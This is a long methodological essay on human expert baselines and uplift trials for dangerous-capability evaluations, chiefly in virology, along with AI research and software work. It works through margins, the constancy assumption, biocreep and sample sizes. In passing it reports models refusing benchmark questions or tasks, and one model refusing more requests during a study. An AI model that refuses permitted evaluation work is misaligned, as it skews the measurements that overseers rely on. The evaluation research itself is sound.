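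When a model scores above experts, the test no longer gives the reassurance that a lower score would give, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. It shows only that the model beat those experts on that test, under those conditions. Models from 2025 beat virologists on written questions, yet models of the same generation gave novices in Active Site's study bad advice about cloning.

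In a safety decision, a human baseline that is too strong is more dangerous than one that is too weak, because it makes a capable model look safely below expert level. Critics of AI research usually worry about weak baselines, which make a model look superhuman and, in a safety decision, cause a false alarm.

### How good the published baselines are

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They used measurement theory to develop recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then turned these into a checklist and applied it to each study. They concluded that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". For example, according to the paper's lay summary, many studies test too few people, and others in effect give the people and the AI different tasks.

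The reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues makes similar recommendations for chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers should describe who the experts were and how they recruited them, how well the experts did, how the human test differed from the AI's, and what they did to get the experts' best work. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

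### Choosing and equipping the experts

Self-reported expertise can be nearly worthless as a predictor of performance. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people and language models on whether "they" in a sentence is singular or plural. Online workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5 percent, and those who didn't scored 69.0 percent. Local students with expertise in English scored 80.8 percent. A model that scored 75 percent would have beaten the self-described experts online but not the students.

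Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) selected experts more strictly for *ABC-Bench*, which had three computer-based biology tasks. They recruited people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming, and checked their résumés. Between 9 and 13 people did each task, with average scores from 20 to 33 percent. Excluding questions that the models refused, every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

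The experts had at most five hours per task. They spent 175 hours in total, or close to five hours per submission, so most of them must have worked almost up to the limit and might have scored higher with more time. Five hours is a reasonable limit for testing whether a model can replace a specialist for an afternoon, but a group planning an attack could give its specialist months. Researchers could give experts more time and record their scores at several points, which would show how much of the model's lead is due only to speed.

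Pay also affects effort. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per finished task, or about $40 an hour. A flat fee rewards experts for finishing, regardless of the quality of their answers. A bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to check their work.

People and models also need the same instructions, tools and scoring. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors in the experts' programs before scoring them, which makes sense in a test of biology if the models' programs get the same correction. The number of attempts should match too, or the report should give both the average score and the share of tasks solved at least once. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times and used its average score, which measures typical performance but may understate what a persistent user could get.

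The experts were barred from using AI, and the rule was enforced with automatic screenshots and by comparing submissions with AI-written answers. The ban is sensible here because if experts copy from a model, the baseline partly measures that model, which makes it harder for the next model to beat the baseline by much. Experts with AI are still worth testing, but as a separate group.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

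The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three published biology tests that developers use most, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and almost six on average. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions.

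For the baseline, virologists answered only questions in the areas they had named as their specialties. They averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own set of questions, and o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists. This is a good design because it compares the model with specialists in their own specialties.

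o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists, but the other 6 percent may not have known more than the model. Suppose every virologist had a true success rate of 22 percent, o3 had one of 44 percent, and each virologist answered 25 questions. About 6 percent of the virologists would still match or beat the model by luck. A percentile from short question sets reflects both skill and luck, so it can't show how many virologists are better than the model.

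The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right answer to each question, so the test measures how often someone agrees with them. An average of 22 percent could mean that the questions are very difficult, or that virologists disagree about them more than expected. If disagreement is part of the reason, some virologists may have been marked wrong for solutions that would have worked in the laboratory. SecureBio suggests that o3 did well because its training data contain the views of many specialists. It also found a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key could be wrong in those cases.

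Newer models score far above this baseline. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61 percent, against 21.6 percent for the experts. It scored about the same on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead. The model's scores exclude questions it refused and come from a version with some safeguards switched off, so they reflect what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user would get. Even if more time and better pay had doubled the experts' score, GPT-6.2 Astra would still lead by about 18 points.

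OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists a virology troubleshooting test among its evaluations. Such a test can show whether a model is better than the last one, but it can no longer support the claim that a leading model is below expert level.

### Two claims and two margins

When models and experts have closer scores, the statistics matter more. The data may not show either that the AI's true average score (A) is below the true average of the kind of expert in question (E) or that it is at least as high. Failing to show that the AI is below expert level therefore doesn't establish that it is at least expert level, or vice versa.

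- **Below expert level.** Researchers start from A − E ≥ −δ₁ and reject this only if the upper confidence limit for the difference lies below −δ₁. The margin δ₁ is how far below experts a model must be before the developer treats it as safe.
- **At least expert level.** Researchers start from A − E ≤ −δ₂ and reject this only if the lower confidence limit lies above −δ₂. The margin δ₂ is the largest shortfall that still counts as doing an expert's job.

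A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to show the first claim. The second is a non-inferiority claim in medicine's original sense, with the expert in place of the existing drug. Unlike uplift, it has a counterpart to M1, the existing drug's whole effect. The counterpart is the gap between experts' and novices' performance, which researchers can measure. On the virology questions, the gap was 17 points. If a model must keep at least half of that advantage to count as a stand-in for an expert, δ₂ is about 8 points, or less if researchers start from the lower confidence limit of the gap.

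Suppose 8 experts average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√8, or about 5.3 points. For a sample this small, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 12.5 points on either side of the average. The AI can repeat the test many times, so for simplicity treat its score as exact. With δ₁ at 5 points and δ₂ at 10, the results are:

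| AI's score | Difference (95% interval) | Below expert level | At least expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 (−32.5 to −7.5) | Shown | Not shown |
| 50 | −10 (−22.5 to +2.5) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 60 | 0 (−12.5 to +12.5) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 65 | +5 (−7.5 to +17.5) | Not shown | Shown |

Even a model that exactly matches the experts' average passes neither test, and any score between 42.5 and 62.5 is inconclusive. With 37 experts, the interval would shrink to about 5 points on either side, and only scores between 50 and 55 would be inconclusive.

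A small sample of experts matters less when the gap between their scores and the AI's is very large. On one of the tasks in *ABC-Bench*, nine experts averaged 20 percent, with a reported uncertainty of 9 points. If that is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 41 percent. Two models got perfect scores on the same task, so they were clearly ahead even though the baseline is imprecise.

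### Twenty-four researchers against the models

AI research is another field in which developers' thresholds depend on whether a model can replace staff. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of a researcher's job, deciding what experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from the results. They recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, with at least two on each of eight tasks.

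People and models worked under the same conditions. They could only propose experiments, and the same separate AI coder carried out all of them without being told whether a person or a model had proposed them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single processor and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

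The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the expert baseline. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81) on the seven tasks that it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78). Suppose "at least expert level" means at least 80 percent of the expert's efficiency. Both models' intervals extend from below 0.8 to above 1, so the results don't show that either model meets this standard or that either is below expert level.

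The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so adding tasks would narrow them more than adding experts would.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of a model's six runs with the best human attempt. This favored the experts, and so did the difference in spending. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a developer could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

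On the other hand, the tasks came with a clear scoring function, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had only done the tasks with the scoring function, so the 0.54 compares them with a model that lacked it. Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call this figure a lower bound.

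The test also leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving. A model can do one part of a job better than an expert without being able to do the whole job. This helps explain why Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", even though it beat experts in *TasteVal*.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

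METR uses human baselines in another way. Instead of comparing scores, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and used the times to measure how hard the tasks were. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the calculation is

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

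where t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log odds are zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. For o3, a leading model in 2025, h was about 110 minutes.

A model completes only about half of the tasks at its horizon, less than an employer would expect of an expert, so the horizon overstates what the model can do reliably. For misuse, a success rate below 50 percent may be enough, because an attacker can try again. The horizon also depends on who is timed. If the people in the baseline take twice as long as real specialists because the code is new to them, every task time doubles, and so does the horizon. The growth rate from one model to the next would not change, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

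The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets its warning threshold at a tenth of the dangerous horizon could get plenty of warning or very little, depending on where that horizon lies.

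### The average expert, the best expert or a team

*TasteVal* compared the AI with the best expert on each task, while *ABC-Bench* and the VCT mostly used averages. The best-expert standard becomes more demanding as researchers recruit more experts. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 3 experts will score about 13 points above the average, the best of 8 about 21 points, and the best of 24 about 29. A developer that wanted to keep its model "below the best human" could therefore recruit more people. A fixed percentile avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of experts. In the same example, the 90th percentile is always about 19 points above the average, though estimating it well takes a lot of experts.

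Serious attackers might also work in groups. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant, recommended in March 2025, to measure how experts do on the VCT when they work together. To estimate roughly how much this could change the comparison, suppose each virologist can answer 22 percent of the questions, independently of the others, and anyone who knows an answer can convince the rest. A team of k people would then score 1 − 0.78^k, which is about 53 percent for three people and 63 percent for four. Four virologists would narrowly beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 percent. Real teams would probably do worse, because experts tend to get stuck on the same questions and the person who is right doesn't always persuade the others.

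*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team of experts on the VCT. That is a large increase to base on a written test whose link to laboratory success is uncertain.

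The right human comparison depends on the threshold. For help with known weapons, the average specialist is a reasonable choice, since a model at that level could replace the kind of person an attacker might otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a small number of world-leading specialists, so beating the average biologist isn't enough to cross it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning about replacing experts when it treats Opus 5.5 as below this threshold, because the model's weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise".

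The judgment may be correct, but a human baseline can give it little statistical support. If Anthropic could persuade five such specialists to take a test, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, it would know the average for all such specialists only to within about 19 points. The judgment has to depend mostly on what the model gets wrong and whether a skilled team could correct those mistakes.

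Eventually, no expert may be good enough to serve as a baseline. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written on leaving the post of AI director at SecureBio, Donoughe points out that once models outperform the best scientists, scientists can't write the answer key either. SecureBio is therefore working on questions about experiments nobody has done yet, so that the results can show who was right. This could work well for predictions, but it works much less well for a new theory or research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the idea was any good.

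## Keeping the comparison valid as models and users change

Researchers measure uplift with the models, tools and people available during the study, and all of these may have changed by the time a developer uses the result. Drug researchers also reuse old results, which requires assuming that the earlier effect still holds. They call this the constancy assumption.

### The constancy assumption

When a non-inferiority trial has no placebo group, researchers take the old drug's effect from earlier trials and assume that it has stayed the same. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, calls this the constancy assumption. If it holds, they can add that effect to the new trial's result:

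new drug over placebo = new drug over old drug + old drug over placebo in earlier trials

Suppose a trial last year found that an older model raised novices' success rate by 11 percentage points compared with the internet alone, and a trial this year finds that a new model raises it 4 points more than the older one does. The new model's total gain over the internet alone is 15 points only if the older model still adds 11. If people have since learned to use the older model better and it now adds 18, the total is 22, and neither trial would reveal this.

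Even the same model can produce different results in two trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in the first, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 in the second, which was not. Chance could explain the gap, since the second trial's groups had only 8 to 10 people. Even so, the first trial alone was weak grounds for treating 2.1 as a known property of the model in later comparisons.

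### What changes, and how fast

Models can change during a trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches every participant at once, the groups are still comparable, but the trial measures a changing product. If it reaches some people earlier than others, members of the AI group no longer get the same treatment.

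A model can also become unavailable during a study. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment. The treatment group in an eight-week trial of Fable 5 running at the time would have been without the model for about a third of the trial.

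One product name can cover two models. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 percent on tasks its safeguards diverted. In an uplift trial with the safeguards on, the most dangerous questions would be the most likely to go to the weaker model, so researchers should record which model gave each answer.

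Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed, labeled version of the model throughout a study. That would keep the model from changing during a trial, but the fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's laboratory trial.

People change as well. One of the interviewed researchers expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that a programming task that took people 8 hours in 2024 might now take them 20 without AI. These numbers seem to be illustrative, but if the task takes 4 hours with AI, the measured speed-up would rise from twofold to fivefold without any improvement in the model. This loss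 of skill matters less for novices in a laboratory, who had no relevant skill to begin with.

The control group's tools also improve. If researchers give the control group the best downloadable model each time they repeat a trial, measured uplift can fall while attackers become more capable. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

### METR's trials with software developers

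Software development provides the clearest example of a comparison that stopped working. In the first half of 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they consider the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were unwilling to work without AI and declined to take part.

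METR (2026) published the raw results anyway, and they point toward a speed-up. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

Random assignment couldn't fix the problem, because developers chose which tasks to include before the tasks were assigned. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

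Suppose that AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of all tasks and 60 percent on the other half, and that all tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 35 percent. If developers keep half of the 60 percent tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 27 percent, and if they keep all of them out, it falls to 10 percent. Losing the developers who benefit most from AI also lowers the measured saving.

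Developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete will be unusually easy, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the restriction. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from picking tasks. But even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

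The change between the two trials is therefore poor evidence of how much AI improved, and it might be poor evidence even without the selection problems. A reanalysis of the 2025 data, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that the effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from a 55 percent cut in working time to nearly a tripling, even with no further progress in AI. The range depends heavily on the assumption, but a single trial can't disprove it.

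If the people who rely most on AI refuse to risk being assigned to a group without it, a biology trial loses the participants who might have gained the most, which would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Active Site recruited novices to take part for eight weeks in 2025, and about the same number dropped out of each group. Recruiting will probably get harder as more people depend on AI.

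### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone a model and vary which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

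This design removes both problems that spoiled the earlier trial, because nobody has to give up AI and nobody can hold back a task. But the pilot had only one task, and the speed-up could be very different on another. A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't mean a result 1.8 times as good. If each doubling of working time adds 5 points to a score, working 1.8 times as fast adds only about 4 points.

Hua's natural experiment found much less difference between models in ordinary work. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and lost access to it during the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

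The two results don't contradict each other. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had about 93 percent of their changes accepted within a week, a ceiling effect that meant even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who wrote them had accepted 95 percent themselves, so the outcome measures little more than whether people kept what they had made. When access returned, the developers also used Fable 5 for only 27 percent of their pull requests, which diluted any benefit.

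Still, natural experiments are cheap, and nobody has to agree to work without the new model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using staggered product launches as natural experiments. To study dangerous capabilities this way, researchers would need a harmless outcome that people already record and that leaves room for improvement.

Comparing two models measures how much a release adds for people who already have the older model, but not how much the newer model adds over having no AI. METR's pilot would have found the same 1.8-fold speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 whether Opus 4.6 makes people 1.2 times or 3 times as fast as they would be without AI. Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast as they would be without AI in the first case, and 5.4 times as fast in the second.

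Fixed tasks also miss changes in what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would never have been worth the time before. An attacker could likewise pick whichever route the model helps with most, and a trial that fixes the route in advance wouldn't detect that. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do with it, and uplift in the value of their work. Value is hard to measure. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondents reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

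### Biocreep

Comparing each new product only with the last one can hide a large change. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator for the next trial, so treatments get worse over time even though each one passed. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

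Two features of real trials make the problem worse. Companies may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials, as *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* points out. Some participants also switch to the other group's treatment. If 10 percent do, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

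For AI, the harm accumulates upward. Suppose that 20 percent of novices succeed without AI, and a developer accepts any release that adds less than 5 points to what was available before:

| Release | Success before | Success with the new model | Added by this release | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 24% | +4 | +4 |
| Second | 24% | 28% | +4 | +8 |
| Third | 28% | 32% | +4 | +12 |
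| Fourth | 32% | 36% | +4 | +16 |

Each release adds less than the margin, but together they add 16 points. While a new drug may turn out better or worse than the old one, so that any decline is partly due to chance, AI developers are trying to make each model more capable, so one should expect a steady rise.

A proper test against the margin would slow this down. Even with 1,000 people per group, a model that truly adds 4 points would pass a test against a 5-point margin only about one time in seven. But if a developer only checks for a significant difference, using 100 people per group, each of the four trials would show none about 90 percent of the time, and all four would show none about two times in three. One trial of the same size comparing the fourth model with no AI would detect the 16-point difference about 73 percent of the time.

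### A reference group that stays the same

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that originally compared the older drug with a placebo. The equivalent in AI evaluations is to keep a group without AI and limit the total uplift. With a limit of 10 points, the first two releases in the table would be acceptable and the third would not.

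Even if the rules for such a group stay the same from trial to trial, its members will change. If people get out of practice and their success rate without AI falls from 20 to 15 percent, measured uplift rises by 5 points although no model has changed. If the web improves and their success rate rises to 25 percent, uplift falls by 5 points. Researchers should therefore publish both groups' success rates along with the difference. Unlike uplift, the success rate with the model doesn't depend on the comparator.

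It is also hard to maintain a control group without AI in fields where everybody uses it, as METR found. Such a group may attract only unusual people, and keeping AI out of its tools gets harder every year.

A second reference group could use an old downloadable model that the researchers have saved, so that no company can update or retire it. If 30 percent of similar recruits succeed with it in one trial and 36 percent in the next, the change must come from the people, the web or chance. Researchers can't use this group to measure the total uplift, but they can use it to detect that constancy has failed. The groups would need to be large, because with 100 people in each trial a 6-point change could easily be chance.

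### Keeping pace with releases

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, proposes in his post for METR that researchers run thorough trials about twice a year, with several models in each. Developers would keep testing every new model with quick benchmarks, and the trials would show whether the benchmark scores could be trusted.

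This seems the most practical schedule available. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap, and Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. But a model released just after one trial begins can't be tested until the next one. If that trial takes two months to run and two more to analyze, the result arrives ten months after the release.

For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests recruiting participants continuously and testing new models as they appear. All the models could then share one control group. This would shorten the wait for results, but if 20 people joined each group every month, a new model's group would still take five months to reach 100. Researchers will be tempted to compensate by comparing the new model's users with control participants from the previous year.

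Reusing old controls in this way saves money but again relies on the constancy assumption. Suppose that 20 percent of an earlier control group succeeded, that 27 percent would succeed today because the web has improved, and that 35 percent succeed with the new model. The reused group gives an uplift of 15 points when the true figure is 8, an error on the cautious side. If people have instead become worse at working without AI, the old group will make the model look safer than it is. Researchers could recruit a small new control group as a check, but with 30 new controls and 100 old ones, they would detect a shift from 20 to 27 percent only about one time in eight.

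The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper version for software. Researchers would estimate once how long each of 50 tasks would take a programmer without AI, then time people using each new model. If the tasks take an hour on average with AI, this costs about $10,000 per model. The post estimates that one example task would have taken a programmer 80 hours in 2022. Estimating how long tasks took before chatbots is useful because researchers can no longer recruit people who have never had access to them. However, an error in the estimate would distort the result for every later model.

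Vaccaro and colleagues would skip most of the trials and predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight given to that score. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and run new trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. This would be fast enough for any release schedule.

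There are too few trials to fit a formula that predicts trial results from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, which used different tasks and measures, and several reported no usable figure. With three trials and three benchmarks, a formula can usually fit past results perfectly but may still fail to predict new ones. New models also tend to score higher than any model in the data, so the forecast has to extrapolate. In six upgrades in Hua's study, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on a coding benchmark, yet none of the changes in accepted work was significant and five of the six were slightly negative. The ceiling effect may explain this, but a formula fitted to those results would predict no benefit from higher benchmark scores.

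A model's uplift can also rise after its release, as users get better at using it and other companies build tools around it. A prediction that is right on release day can therefore be too low a year later. Researchers could measure this change by retesting the previous trial's model alongside the new ones. For now, benchmark forecasts are more useful for choosing which models to include in the next trial than for clearing a model without a trial.

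### Releases that a developer can reverse

Righetti makes the twice-yearly schedule conditional on developers being able to meaningfully reverse their release decisions. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Withdrawal can be fast. When Fable 5 was suspended, its users stopped using it within a day.

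However, three-quarters of those developers' pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8, so withdrawing a model removes only its advantage over the next best one. Withdrawal also leaves attackers with any answers they have already saved. A company can tighten safeguards quickly only if it has already built and tested them, which can take months. Righetti argues that companies should do this work before a trial shows the need.

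The harm during the wait must also be tolerable. With the invented inputs used earlier to derive a margin, each point of uplift causes 0.2 deaths per year, so 15 undetected points would cause about 2.5 deaths in ten months. With the worst inputs, they would cause about 375, and no reasonable government would accept a ten-month wait.

A downloadable model never meets the condition, so its developer needs the trial's result before publishing the weights, even if that delays the release by months.

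## A trial design worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to see trial results for a new model, M, before deciding whether to release it more widely. This example's results are invented, but its task and expected success rates come from Active Site's trial.

Adults with almost no laboratory experience spend eight weeks on Active Site's three core tasks, using harmless materials. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of three groups. The control group has the internet with AI blocked. The second group gets a day of training in using M, then has the internet and M with its safeguards off. The third group has the internet and a human expert who teaches them. This group is the positive control, which shows whether good help improves performance on these tasks.

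- Estimand: the change that eight weeks' access to M makes in the share of such novices who complete all three tasks, counting everyone in their original group.
- Comparator: the internet, with every AI tool blocked, including search summaries.
- Endpoint: success at all three tasks by the last day, as measured by instruments and by staff who do not know the groups.
- Margin: M passes only if the trial rules out an uplift of 10 percentage points or more.

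Under the central guesses in the earlier expected-harm calculation, a 10-point margin is acceptable only if M's safeguards stop at least half of attackers, so a pass would not justify removing those safeguards. For comparison, *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among trials that set it as a difference in proportions, with an interquartile range of 3 to 10 points.

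Some medical trials have a similar design. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* (Tang, Yu and Tang, 2014) discusses trials that compare a new drug with an existing one and add a placebo group to check assay sensitivity. In the trial of M, the control group corresponds to the placebo group and the teacher to the existing drug.

### How many people it needs

The usual formula for the size of each group is

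n per group = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (Δ − d)²

- n is the number of people in each of the two groups that the test compares, here the control group and the group with M.
- α is the chance of passing a model whose uplift is exactly at the margin. Here it is 0.025, one-sided, which corresponds to using the upper end of a 95% interval.
- β is the chance that a model with true uplift d fails to pass. The power is 1 − β, here 90 percent.
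- z₁₋α and z₁₋β are the points on the standard bell curve with a share of 1 − α or 1 − β below them, here 1.960 and 1.282.
- p₁ is the true success rate without M, and p₂ is the rate with it.
- Δ is the margin and d is the true uplift, p₂ − p₁, both written as proportions, so 10 points is 0.10.

Active Site's groups succeeded 6.6 and 5.2 percent of the time, so this calculation assumes 6 percent for both. The first factor is 3.242², or 10.51. The bracketed term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.1128. Dividing their product by 0.10² gives 118.5, so each group needs 119 people. The table also shows the numbers from the score test, a more careful method.

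| Margin | M adds nothing: formula | M adds nothing: score test | M adds 2 points: formula | M adds 2 points: score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 475 | 509 | 1,518 | 1,567 |
| 10 points | 119 | 144 | 214 | 243 |
| 15 points | 53 | 72 | 81 | 102 |

The size of the trial depends mostly on the distance between the true uplift and the margin, because the formula squares it. With a 5-point margin, a model that adds 2 points leaves a distance of 3, and the trial has to be more than three times as large as for a model that adds nothing. *Through the looking glass* explains that drug researchers can shrink a trial by assuming that the new drug is slightly better than the old one. A developer could do the same by assuming that M makes novices slightly worse. If d is −2 points, the 10-point margin needs only 70 people per group. Planning for a small positive uplift would be more honest,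 since developers build models to be useful.

The formula is a poor approximation when successes are few. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives it for non-inferiority trials only when success rates are not close to 0 or 100 percent. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), writing about the trial-planning program *artbin*, advise against trusting the answer if the expected number of successes or failures in any group is below about 5. With 53 people and a 6 percent success rate, about three successes are expected.

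The Wald test uses this formula, which calculates the standard error as if the observed success rates were the true ones. With 53 people per group, a model that truly adds 15 points would pass a Wald test against that margin about 3.5 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* found that antibiotic trials used the Wald method most often, and recommends against it. The choice of method could change the conclusion in about 2 percent of cases.

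The score test instead uses the standard error that would apply if the uplift were equal to the margin, which makes the test harder to pass when successes are rare. Even then, Marley-Zagar and colleagues suggest that researchers worried about small numbers check the power by simulation, running the planned trial thousands of times on a computer.

A worse problem is that the formula requires the fewest people when the task is impossible. For a 10-point margin, it gives 337 people per group instead of 119 if 20 percent of each group succeeds, but zero if nobody can succeed. The trial includes the taught group to check that the task can be done.

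The trial assigns 150 people to each of the two main groups, slightly more than the 144 that the score test needs, and 50 to the taught group. If teaching raises success to 40 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that the 95% interval for the gain from teaching will lie entirely above 10 points. The developer should require this result before accepting a pass.

The comparison between M and the control group would then turn out roughly as follows:

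| True uplift | Below the margin | Inconclusive | Above the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 points | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 15 points | under 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 20 points | 0% | 31% | 69% |

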